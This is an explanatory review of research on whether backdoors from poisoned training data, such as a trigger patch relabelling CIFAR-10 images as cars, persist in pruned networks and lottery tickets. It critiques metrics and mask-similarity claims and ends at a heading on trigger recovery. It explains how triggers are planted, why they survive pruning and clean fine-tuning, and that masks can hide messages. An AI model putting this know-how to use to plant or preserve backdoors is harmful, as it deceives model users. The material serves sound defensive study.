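# Do lottery tickets and sparse networks inherit backdoors from poisoned training data?

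## What are backdoors, pruned networks and lottery tickets?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers commonly plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training examples so that the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training.

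A neural network computes its output using weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units. Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights. Engineers have known for decades that they can prune most of the weights in a trained network, often 90%, with little or no loss of accuracy. The result is called a sparse network, while a network that still has all its weights is called dense. Sparse networks need less storage and can need less computation, which matters on phones and other small devices.

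A network trained on poisoned data can learn a backdoor along with its intended task. If someone then prunes most of its weights, the network can still perform the intended task. It is much less clear what happens to the backdoor, or whether a network that was sparse from the start could have learned it at all.

### Poisoning an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, dogs and deer. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker takes 500 of the training images, pastes the same 5 by 5 pixel patch into the upper right corner of each (25 of the image's 1,024 pixels), and relabels all 500 as cars. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The altered images show dogs, ships and deer, so only the patch reliably predicts the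 label "car" in them, and the network learns to use it. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used essentially this set-up to study how backdoors behave in heavily pruned networks.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the method in *BadNets* (2017). They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of digits with the trigger. They then poisoned a street-sign detector so that it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. A customer who tests such a network on held-out data won't notice the backdoor, because those data contain no triggers.

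The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. This rate can mislead because an attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

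Relabelling dogs as cars makes this a dirty-label attack, because a person looking through the data could spot the false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but keeps their labels correct. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Most of the evidence on removing backdoors therefore comes from small images with crude triggers.

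### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that the network classifies as cars after the tester pastes the patch onto them. A successful attack leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged and pushes ASR towards 100%. Such attacks are not hard to carry out. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), ASR was at least 96.7% for every classifier tested on two simple image collections, including a linear classifier and a random forest, neither of which is a neural network.

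Papers differ on which test examples count toward attack success rate (ASR). *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, leaves out examples that already belong to the attacker's class. Chen and colleagues count all test examples. If the attacker's class is cars, 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images already belong to it, so a perfect classifier that ignored the patch would have an ASR of 10% with the cars included and 0% without them. The choice matters little when ASR is 99%, but it makes an ASR of 15% harder to interpret.

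A third measure, the untriggered target rate, matters more for sparse networks than for dense ones. It is the share of non-car images without a patch that the network classifies as cars. A network that has lost so many weights that it labels every image "car" has an ASR of 100%, an untriggered target rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. The patch makes no difference to this network's output, so it has no working backdoor, even though ASR alone would suggest that the backdoor survived pruning intact. The evidence for a backdoor is the gap between ASR and the untriggered target rate.

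Few papers report this baseline, the share of prompts without the trigger on which a poisoned model still gives the attacker's output. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it for language models that write by filling in blanked-out words. For one type of attack, the paper covers eight combinations of model and attack goal. In seven of them the baseline was 0% to 4%. In the eighth, where the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, it was 18%, against an ASR of 89%, so the trigger accounts for about 71 of the 89 points.

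Another baseline for ASR is how often a network trained without poisoned data makes the same mistake. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained a network on correct labels and tested it on images containing the trigger. It mistook 0.1% of trucks for deer but 6.1% of dogs for cats, because dogs look like cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore mean that a dog-to-cat attack had failed completely, but that a truck-to-deer attack had a small but real effect.

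### Removing weights

Researchers usually write θ for the list of all the weights in a network and m for the mask, a list of the same length made of zeros and ones. The pruned network is m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. If θ is (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, 0.01, −0.7) and m is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), then m ⊙ θ is (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, −0.7). Two of the five weights have been removed, so the sparsity is 40%. This mask follows the most common pruning rule, magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they contribute least.

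Sparsity figures from different papers are not always directly comparable, because papers define the word differently. Sparsity normally means the share of weights removed, but *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses it for the share remaining. Chen and colleagues do the same in one place, where they describe a network with 0.05% of its weights left as having "0.05% sparsity" rather than 99.95%.

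In unstructured pruning, a mask can remove any single weight. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls this the finest-grained kind. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a channel (one of the parallel feature maps in an image network) or an attention head in a language model. The choice between them depends mostly on hardware. *PQuantML* (2026) explains that scattered zeros force irregular memory access, and modern chips gain little speed from them. Removing whole channels leaves a smaller but regular network that runs faster, though it usually cannot reach such high sparsity. A compromise called N:M pruning removes N weights from every group of M neighbours.

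The choice between structured and unstructured pruning could also matter for backdoors. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their street-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. Structured pruning can remove such neurons entirely, while unstructured pruning may remove only some of their connections.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

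Engineers used to find it hard to train a pruned network from scratch. If they kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random values and retrained the network, it usually performed worse than the dense original. Frankle and Carbin found that the starting values were part of the problem. They conjectured that a dense network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Formally, if the dense network starts at θ₀ and reaches accuracy a after j steps, the conjecture is that there is a mask m, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that training m ⊙ θ₀ reaches accuracy of at least a in at most j steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, on the idea that its connections had drawn lucky starting values.

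A persuasive control experiment showed that both the mask and the starting weights mattered. On a small digit-reading network, winning tickets kept the original accuracy until only about 3% of the weights were left. With the same masks but new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall when 21% were left.

The search procedure is iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). In its current form it runs as follows.

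1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and set every entry of the mask to 1.
2. Train for a short while, k steps, and save the weights at that point as θₖ.
3. Train the masked network m ⊙ θₖ to the end.
4. Among the weights that remain, find the 20% with the smallest magnitudes and set their mask entries to 0.
5. Rewind: put the surviving weights back to their saved values in θₖ. Return to step 3, and stop when the network is sparse enough.

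Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so a fraction 0.8ⁿ survives after n rounds. Ten rounds leave 10.7%, so reaching 90% sparsity takes eleven. After 34 rounds, 0.05% remains, which is roughly 140 weights in ResNet-20, a common image network for CIFAR-10 with about 274,000 weights. Each round also requires a nearly complete training run, so finding a ticket that small takes more than thirty times as much computation as training the dense network. Frankle and Carbin also found tickets by removing all the unwanted weights at once, but pruning in rounds produced smaller tickets that were still accurate.

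### Why rewind to an early epoch?

The original procedure had no step 2 and reset the surviving weights to θ₀, which is the same as setting k to zero. This worked on small networks. On deeper ones trained at normal learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each weight update), the subnetworks that IMP found did no better than the same subnetworks with new random weights. Frankle and Carbin could fix this only by lowering the learning rate or raising it gradually from zero.

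Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed going back to a point slightly after the start. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they could then remove 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-20, and train the rest from epoch 6 of 90 with no loss of accuracy. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

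*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, gave a better explanation of why this works. Training presents the examples in random order, so two runs from identical starting weights end with different final weights. The researchers trained pairs of identical copies and blended each pair's final weights in varying proportions. If every blend works about as well as the two trained networks, the runs have in effect reached the same solution; if the blends fail, the random order has led them to different ones. Very sparse subnetworks of ResNet-20 and of VGG-16, another standard image network, failed this test when reset to their random starting weights, and their accuracy was 3.2 and 2.8 percentage points below that of the full networks, respectively. They passed when rewound to steps 500 and 1,000 of 63,000, respectively, and their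 accuracy caught up with the full networks at about the same points.

The first one or two percent of training seems to determine which solution these networks will reach, and a very sparse subnetwork seems to be too easily diverted before then. This result is less striking than the original one, because a subnetwork that starts from θₖ has already had some training. Frankle and colleagues called such a subnetwork "matching" instead of "winning".

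In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) successfully rewound large networks all the way to their random start by using a training method that passes the blending test from the beginning. They also argued that IMP could not have found its tickets without first training the dense network, which casts doubt on the idea that a lucky subnetwork already exists and only needs to be found. Early rewinding is still the standard advice for deep networks, including in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026).

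Chen and colleagues ran IMP on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and rewinding the rest to their values at epoch 3 of 200. Their only change to the method was to keep the trained weights after the last round of pruning instead of rewinding them. They called the result a Trojan ticket. A Trojan ticket is a trained network, whereas a lottery ticket is a starting point for training. A lottery ticket must also be accurate by definition, but a Trojan ticket need not be.

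### Inheritance and susceptibility

A lottery ticket is one way to get a sparse network. Pruning after training is simpler and takes far less compute. Developers train the dense network once, remove weights, perhaps train a little more to repair the damage (fine-tuning), and deploy the result. A third way is sparse-from-scratch training, which applies the mask from the first step and either keeps it fixed or changes it during training, so no one trains the dense network to completion.

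Backdoors in sparse networks raise two questions. The first is inheritance, or whether a patch that makes the dense network label dogs as cars still does so after most of the weights are removed. The second is susceptibility, or whether a network that is already sparse learns the rule when trained on the 500 doctored images. The answers could easily differ. A backdoor might survive pruning because the remaining weights happen to carry it, while a network of the same size that started without the backdoor might never have learned it.

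A network trained sparse from scratch has no earlier backdoor to inherit, so the only question is how susceptible it is to learning one from poisoned data. For a network pruned after training, the question is whether the backdoor survives pruning. This is harder to answer if the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data, because the clean data alone may erase the backdoor. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work for not separating the effect of pruning from that of the clean data.

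Whether a lottery ticket experiment measures inheritance or susceptibility depends on what the experimenters did last. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, retrained their tickets on poisoned data before measuring the attack success rate (ASR), so their figures are mainly about susceptibility. The Trojan tickets of Chen and colleagues come closer to a test of inheritance, because no training follows the final cut. But every earlier round of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) did train on the poisoned data, so by the time 0.05% of the weights remained, the network had had more than thirty chances to relearn the backdoor.

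## Does a lottery ticket found on poisoned data keep the backdoor?

No published experiment has answered this directly. In the closest one, Yin and colleagues searched for tickets on poisoned data, measured an attack success rate above 87% in every ticket, and concluded that lottery tickets are as vulnerable as dense networks. But they retrained each ticket on poisoned data before measuring it, so we can't tell from the success rate alone how much of the backdoor came from the search and how much from the retraining.

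### Early-Bird tickets with a backdoor

Yin and colleagues were considering federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own private data and send a central server only the resulting weights. An attacker who controls one device can poison its data, which never reach the server. *LotteryFL* (2020) had proposed that each device find a lottery ticket on its local data, reset the surviving weights to their initial random values, and exchange only the ticket, which reduces the amount of data to send. Each device's mask then reflects its own data, which helps to personalise the model but may be a weakness if some of the data are poisoned.

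Most of the experiments, however, involve a single network and no server. They also use the Early-Bird ticket, which takes less compute to find than an IMP ticket and which You, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Drawing early-bird tickets*. The method trains the dense network as usual. After each epoch, it ranks the network's channels by a learned scaling factor, the number by which a normalisation layer multiplies each channel's output, and records the mask that would remove the lowest 30%, 50% or 70%. The mask changes a lot at first and then settles. Once it has changed little from one epoch to the next five times in a row, the method applies it and trains the remaining channels to the end. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the masks settled between epochs 9 and 31 of 160.

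Unlike an IMP ticket, an Early-Bird ticket is therefore pruned only once and loses whole channels. Its surviving weights keep the values they had when the mask settled instead of being rewound.

Yin and colleagues stamped a 4 by 4 pixel trigger in a bottom corner of some images, which made up 5% of the training set. The trigger was either a white square or a square of random pixels. They attacked VGG16 and ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets. The results for the white square were as follows.

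| Network and data | ASR, dense | ASR, 70% pruned | Clean accuracy, dense | Clean accuracy, 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 95.59% | 96.69% | 92.55% | 92.34% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 87.50% | 90.59% | 69.97% | 63.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.28% | 97.22% | 90.66% | 90.06% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 89.03% | 89.67% | 69.46% | 65.04% |

The random-pixel trigger worked even better, with an ASR of at least 99.24% in every setting. Pruning 70% of the channels did not protect these networks. For VGG16 the ASR rose slightly with each step of pruning, though by only one point on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. With one figure per setting, it is impossible to tell whether such small rises are meaningful. *Quarantine*, which did use IMP, likewise found that backdoors persisted below 90% sparsity.

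The ASR and clean accuracy in each row of the table belong to different networks. Yin and colleagues retrained each backdoored ticket twice, once on poisoned data to measure ASR and once on benign data to measure clean accuracy. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, for example, the 90.59% ASR comes from the first network and the 63.00% clean accuracy from the second. The first network's clean accuracy is unknown, as is how often it predicts the target class for images without the trigger. Because ASR was measured after full training on triggered images, the results show only that a network with 70% of its channels removed can learn a backdoor.

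The clean accuracies look like a more promising sign of inheritance, since those networks were not trained on poisoned data after the search. On CIFAR-100, the backdoored VGG16 ticket with 70% pruned scored 63.00%, against 69.91% for a benign ticket. A gap of nearly seven points after clean retraining would suggest that the poisoned search did lasting damage.

The benign figures for VGG16 are doubtful. All six accuracies that Yin and colleagues list for pruned benign VGG16 networks match, to the second decimal, those that You and colleagues had published for a version of their method using 8-bit arithmetic. On CIFAR-100, accuracies of 71.34%, 70.53% and 69.91% correspond to 10%, 30% and 50% pruning in the earlier paper but to 30%, 50% and 70% in the later one. Yin and colleagues probably took their baseline from the earlier paper and put the CIFAR-100 figures in the wrong columns. If so,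 the seven-point gap compares networks with different amounts of pruning and different arithmetic.

ResNet-18 gives a better comparison, because You and colleagues have no matching CIFAR figures for it. On CIFAR-100, the backdoored network was 2.1 points less accurate than the benign one when dense and 5.0 points less accurate when 70% pruned. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 2.1 to 3.0 points. This hints that something harmful from the poisoned search survives clean retraining, though lower accuracy on ordinary images is not itself a backdoor. The evidence is weak because these are single runs and the dense networks, which have no mask, already differ by two points.

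### Mask, starting weights and retraining data

A retrained ticket can get a backdoor from its mask, the weights it starts retraining from, or the retraining data. Only the first two count as inheritance.

Tickets differ in how much they could inherit from poisoned data. *LotteryFL* resets a ticket to its random initial weights, so at that point only the mask has been influenced by the poisoned data. An IMP ticket with early rewinding also keeps weights from the first few epochs. An Early-Bird ticket keeps the mask and weights from epoch 9 or later, so it should be the most likely of the three to carry a backdoor.

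Research on watermarks shows how much retraining data can do without any contribution from the search. A company that wants to be able to prove a stolen network is its own can train the network to give prearranged labels to a secret set of odd images, then test a suspect copy on those images. This is technically a backdoor, though the owner plants it. *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (Chen, Chen et al., 2021) applied the idea to tickets found by IMP with rewinding to an early checkpoint, using abstract pictures unlike anything in CIFAR as the secret images.

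The experiments used ResNet-20 with about 19% of its weights left on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. A ticket retrained on ordinary data alone gave the prearranged label to 16% of the secret images on CIFAR-10 and to none on CIFAR-100. When the retraining data included the secret images, it gave that label to 91% and 90% of them, respectively, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.0 points. The search for the ticket had not used the secret images, so retraining alone produced almost all of the response, even with about four fifths of the weights removed.

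Memorising a fixed set of pictures differs somewhat from learning that a patch means "car" on any photograph, and the test here used the same pictures as the training. But a simple patch should, if anything, be easier to learn than a set of unrelated pictures. An ASR of 97% after retraining on poisoned data is therefore roughly what one would expect even from a ticket found on clean data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also pruned the finished watermarked networks without retraining them, a small test of inheritance. On CIFAR-10, removing another 20% of the surviving weights reduced the response to the secret images from 91% to 81%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 87.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same cut left a response of 16% and a clean accuracy of 50.1%. In both cases, the response to the secret images fell more than clean accuracy did. The researchers still count this as resilience because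 a thief would have to ruin the network to remove the watermark, which is reasonable for their purpose.

### Why early rewinding may not remove a backdoor

Lottery ticket methods for deep networks usually rewind the surviving weights to their values from an early epoch rather than to their random initial values, so the weights keep a little of what the network learned from the poisoned data. Whether that includes the backdoor depends on how early the network learns the trigger, and the evidence is that networks often learn it very early.

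Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small image network on each poisoned dataset. They tracked the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, separately for triggered and clean images. With every attack, the loss on triggered images fell much faster than the loss on clean images. With six of the nine, it was almost zero after two epochs, when the network was still far from fitting the clean images.

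Their explanation is that ordinary photographs vary in difficulty and some take many epochs to fit, while a trigger predicts its label perfectly from the start. They also argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that was hard to learn would need far more poisoned images to work. The slower attacks show that an attacker can avoid it to some extent. One overlays a faint wave on the whole image, and the other two manipulate the network's internal features instead of adding an obvious patch.

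*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences, from 2023 to 2025, that build on this finding by relying on poisoned examples behaving differently early in training. Li and colleagues also based a defence on the finding. They trained the network for 20 epochs while holding the loss on ordinary examples at a moderate level, took the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspects, and then trained the network to get the suspects wrong. Against a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced ASR from 100% to 3%.

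A ticket rewound to epoch 3, as the Trojan tickets in *Quarantine* were, may therefore return to weights that already respond to the trigger. But the comparison with Li and colleagues is not exact, because how fast a network learns the backdoor depends on the number of triggered images. With 5,000 in the training set, two epochs give the network 10,000 exposures to the trigger. With 500, as in the standard example of a 1% poisoning rate, three epochs give it only 1,500. Li and colleagues confirm that the loss on triggered images falls more slowly at lower poisoning rates. So at 1% poisoning the backdoor may be only half formed at epoch 3, or barely present. No one seems to have measured the ASR of the weights at the rewinding point, though this would take little compute.

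There is much less doubt about Early-Bird tickets, because the weights they take into retraining almost certainly contain the backdoor. You et al. found that the masks settled at epoch 9 at the earliest. If 5% of 50,000 training images carry triggers, the network has processed triggered images more than 20,000 times by then.

*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) gives another reason to suspect the rewinding point. It varied the examples used in the early steps of training to test what those steps contribute to a lottery ticket. Training on only the easiest examples, for half the usual number of steps, still gave starting weights from which the tickets matched full accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on the hardest examples was little better than skipping the early steps. A rewinding point therefore seems to be useful because of what the network first learns from easy examples. Images with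 a trigger are among the easiest examples, so the network could easily learn the backdoor along with the early knowledge that a ticket needs.

The same study found that selecting easy examples protects the early steps against random label errors, because a wrongly labelled image is usually hard to fit. Selecting easy examples is unlikely to protect against poisoning in the same way, because the trigger consistently predicts the wrong label. Li and colleagues treat an unusually low loss as a sign of poisoning. A developer who built a rewinding point from the easiest images might therefore include a higher share of triggered images than the full dataset contains.

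A dense-network experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a backdoor in the starting weights could survive retraining on clean data. They took a network with an ASR of 100%, discarded the 20% of training examples that looked most suspicious, and fine-tuned all the layers on the rest. ASR stayed at 99.12%. Training a new network from random weights on the same remaining data gave an ASR of 11.21%, with slightly higher clean accuracy (86.02% against 83.64%). The data were the same, so the difference must come mostly from what the old weights already contained and how much fine-tuning changed them.

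Retraining a ticket starts from partly trained weights, like fine-tuning, but runs for many epochs and usually at a high learning rate, like training from scratch. A high learning rate moves the weights further and gives clean data more chance to overwrite the backdoor. The dense result shows that a backdoor can persist through further training, but not how much of it would remain after a full retraining run.

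With Early-Bird tickets, a cautious developer could keep the mask and draw new random weights, which would remove the starting weights as a source of the backdoor and leave only the mask as a possible source. Haoran You and colleagues tested this method for other reasons. Across two networks and both CIFAR datasets, it was at most 1.7 percentage points less accurate than keeping the weights, and in one setting it was slightly more accurate. The method is not an option for tickets made by removing single weights, because Frankle and Carbin found that those tickets no longer train well from new random weights.

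### Does the backdoor change the mask?

Yin and colleagues claim that a lottery ticket found on poisoned data keeps the backdoor. They fixed all the random seeds, so that two runs on the same benign data gave identical masks, and then compared the benign mask with one from poisoned data. These two masks were between 58% and 80% similar, and they attributed the difference to the backdoor's effect on the ticket's structure.

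What these percentages mean depends on the definition. Yin and colleagues compute similarity from the Hamming distance between two masks, which is the number of positions at which one mask has a 0 and the other has a 1. A similarity of 70% thus means that the masks agree at 70% of positions, counting channels that both keep and channels that both remove. Two masks with nothing in common will also agree at many positions by luck. If each removes a share p of the channels at random, both remove a given channel with probability p² and both keep it with probability (1 − p)², so the expected agreement is

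p² + (1 − p)².

If two random masks each prune 30% of the channels, their expected agreement is 58%, with 9% of channels pruned in both and 49% kept in both. The expected agreement is 50% at 50% pruned and 58% at 70% pruned. Both networks have around 4,000 channels, so the agreement between random masks would rarely differ from these values by more than one or two percentage points. The table compares these values with the agreement between the benign and white-square masks.

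| Masks compared | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random masks | 58% | 50% | 58% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 67.09% | 71.12% | 77.37% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 66.62% | 75.80% | 74.29% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.42% | 58.75% | 58.25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.67% | 78.04% | 75.46% |

Most of the pairs agree more than chance would predict, but the range between chance and full agreement is narrow. VGG16's 67% agreement at 30% pruned is only about a fifth of the way from random to identical. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 70% pruned, the 58.25% agreement is what two unrelated masks would give.

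Even the agreement above chance may be partly an artefact of the pruning rule, which ranks channels across the whole network and so removes many more from some layers than from others. If two networks both remove 90% of the channels in the same half of their layers and 50% in the other half, for an average of 70%, their masks will agree at 66% of positions even if they choose the channels within each layer at random. The chance levels of 58% and 50% are therefore the lowest possible for masks that remove the same share of channels from each layer.

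This also weakens Yin and colleagues' argument about "key neurons". They plot the channels that survive in both the benign and the backdoored network when 30% of channels are pruned. Because these shared channels fill most of the plot, they infer that a core of important units survives with or without a backdoor. But two masks that each keep 70% of the channels will almost inevitably share most of them. In the VGG16 comparison on CIFAR-10, an agreement of 67.09% means that the backdoored mask kept about 76% of the channels in the benign one, while a random mask would have kept 70%.

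The argument works better for VGG16 at 70% pruned, where the ticket's overlap with the benign mask is about 62%, compared with 30% expected by chance. Yin and colleagues also show that the more important a channel is in the benign network, the more likely the backdoored ticket is to keep it. But the ResNet-18 ticket on CIFAR-10 weakens the argument. At 70% pruned, its overlap was about 30%, no better than chance, yet it still reached 90.06% clean accuracy after benign retraining, so that network evidently did not need any particular set of channels.

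The benign baseline of 100% is a larger problem. A repeat run with fixed seeds and identical data is the same computation, so it has to produce the same mask. The poisoned run has about 13 triggered images in every batch of 256, so it differs from the first batch onwards. Small differences early in training tend to grow, and any other change to the data might have moved the mask just as far. The experiment lacks a run with the same seeds and a harmless change, such as the same patches with correct labels, or 5% of the photographs swapped for others.

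Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, ran the experiment closest to this control. They searched for a ticket five times using the same starting weights and the same unpoisoned data, without fixing other sources of randomness, such as the order of the images. The resulting masks overlapped about as much as they would by chance, both on a small network and on ResNet-18. When Grosse and Backes fixed some of the randomness, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

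Grosse and Backes removed single weights rather than channels and trained for only 15 epochs, so their numbers don't apply directly here. Still, if reshuffling clean data can produce an unrelated mask, an unrelated mask is poor evidence of a backdoor. And if fixed randomness produces overlap between networks that learned different tasks, the seeds may account for much of the overlap in Yin and colleagues' table, so that overlap is poor evidence of a shared core of key neurons.

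One of Yin and colleagues' experiments does include benign variation. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten simulated devices, poisoned the data on three of them, and compared the ten masks. The masks from the poisoned devices were visibly less similar to the benign masks than the benign masks were to one another. Each benign device had its own images, so different data alone can't explain the pattern. This is the best evidence in the paper that poisoning changes a mask in a distinctive way, though it rests on a single heat map with three poisoned devices.

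The devices in this test all had the same mix of classes, but *LotteryFL* is meant for devices whose data differ. One person's phone may hold mostly photographs of cats, and another's mostly photographs of cars. Benign masks should differ more in that case, so a server looking for odd masks might flag a benign device with unusual photographs. Yin and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Could a mask hold a backdoor by itself?

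A changed mask is only dangerous if the change can bring the backdoor back. This is possible because a mask, though only a list of zeros and ones, can hold a lot of learned information. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) applied masks to networks with random weights and never trained the weights. Masks built by a simple rule gave 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Masks optimised directly reached 95.3% and 65.4%. If choosing which random weights to keep is enough to classify about two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images correctly, it should also be enough to detect a backdoor trigger such as a white square in a corner.

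A mask can also prepare a network to learn particular features later. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studied networks so small and regular that researchers can read each learned feature as a pattern of plus and minus signs. It applied masks from different pruning methods to the same starting weights and examined the results before any sparse training. With one method in particular, many of the features the network would eventually learn were already in the right places, either complete or with only one sign wrong.

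For a backdoored ticket, this would mean that resetting the weights to their random initial values does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The mask could leave the network close to a trigger detector, which a little training might complete. But nothing in clean retraining data would push the network to complete it, and the toy study did not involve triggers. A backdoor also seems much more likely to fit in a mask over single weights, which has nearly 15 million entries for VGG16, than in an Early-Bird mask, which has one entry for each of about 4,200 channels.

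Chen, Chen and colleagues showed that such a mask can hold information unrelated to the task. In addition to their secret images, they wrote a QR code into the ticket itself. They found the region of the mask that already looked most like the code, in one of the less heavily pruned early layers, changed its zeros and ones to match, and then trained the network as usual. The change lowered accuracy by between 0.11 and 0.29 percentage points on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18.

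Fine-tuning could not erase the code in the mask, since it changes only the values of the surviving weights. Further pruning eventually erased it. On ResNet-20, the code was still readable after pruning another 20% of the weights, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 had by then fallen from 91.4% to 88.0%. On ResNet-18, pruning another 10% garbled the embedded word "signature".

An attacker could presumably hide a message in a mask in the same way. But a QR code doesn't affect the network's behaviour, and someone has to extract the mask and scan it to read the code. A backdoor has to affect the output, and it would have to keep doing so after retraining had changed every surviving weight. The watermark shows that masks have spare capacity and that clean training can't erase what is stored there, so a network could in principle inherit a backdoor through its mask. No one has demonstrated a mask that causes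 a backdoor to return.

### The missing measurement

Yin and colleagues retrained tickets on benign data, using masks and starting weights from poisoned training, but reported only the clean accuracy of the resulting networks. They could have measured how much of the backdoor remained by pasting the white square onto the test images and counting how often the networks predicted the attacker's label. No later study appears to have done this.

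The figure also matters for their proposed defence. When the server finds a mask unlike the others, it fine-tunes that device's ticket on clean data, then merges the ticket into the shared model as usual. They report no ASR for tickets after this fine-tuning, and cite earlier work to support the claim that it helps. In Li and colleagues' dense network, fine-tuning every layer on filtered data left the backdoor working on 99% of triggered images. If sparse networks behave similarly, the server would add the backdoor to the shared model even after detecting the poisoned ticket.

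## Why can a backdoor outlast ordinary accuracy when almost every weight is removed?

Yin and colleagues retrained their tickets on poisoned data before testing them, which hid whatever the tickets had inherited. Chen and colleagues tested their Trojan tickets directly after the final pruning. With about 0.05% of its weights left, a ResNet-20 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data classified only 11.38% of ordinary test images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Yet it assigned 94.49% of images with the patch to the attacker's class.

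Chen and colleagues concluded that the features a network learns for a trigger are much more stable under pruning than the features it learns for ordinary images. This is probably true to some extent, but the two percentages don't establish it, because a network that gave the attacker's class for every image would score almost the same.

### How the tickets were made

Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images with a coloured patch, ran iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) with rewinding to epoch 3, and kept the trained weights after the last pruning round. They used no clean data at any stage because they wanted to represent a developer who has a dataset from an untrusted source and nothing to check it against.

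Up to about 90% sparsity, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stayed close to those of the dense network. Beyond that, clean accuracy fell towards chance, while ASR stayed high for much longer and peaked near the end of the pruning run. Chen and colleagues call the subnetwork at this peak the "winning Trojan ticket", although it is nearly useless for its intended task.

If pruning removes the ordinary task but leaves the backdoor, a defender can use the remaining subnetwork for detection, searching it for the trigger with less interference. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) and need another way to find the sparsity at which it peaks.

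### The Trojan score

Chen and colleagues find the peak with a variant of the blending test that Frankle and colleagues used on pairs of trained networks. They take a ticket φ, fine-tune a copy of it for k steps to get φₖ, and blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If E is the error rate on the training data, the Trojan score is

S = max E(αφ + (1 − α)φₖ) − ½[E(φ) + E(φₖ)],

where the maximum runs over all values of α from 0 to 1. The score is the height of the worst blend's error above the average error of the two endpoints. The defender computes it at every sparsity and picks the ticket with the highest score. Chen and colleagues used k = 10, and found in ten repeated runs that seven or more steps were enough to identify the right ticket.

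The formula has no term for a trigger. Because the blends include α = 0 and α = 1, S is always at least half the difference between E(φ) and E(φₖ). If a ticket has an error rate of 89% and ten steps of fine-tuning reduce it to 60%, the score is at least 14.5 percentage points. At a 1% poisoning rate, the triggered images can change E by at most one percentage point, so the score comes almost entirely from ordinary images.

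The score therefore identifies a subnetwork whose error changes greatly with a little more training. Chen and colleagues also plotted the training error around their tickets and found that winning Trojan tickets usually lie in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error steeply. They observed in their experiments that such a point coincides with the ASR peak, but this doesn't follow from the score's definition.

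### Recovering the trigger

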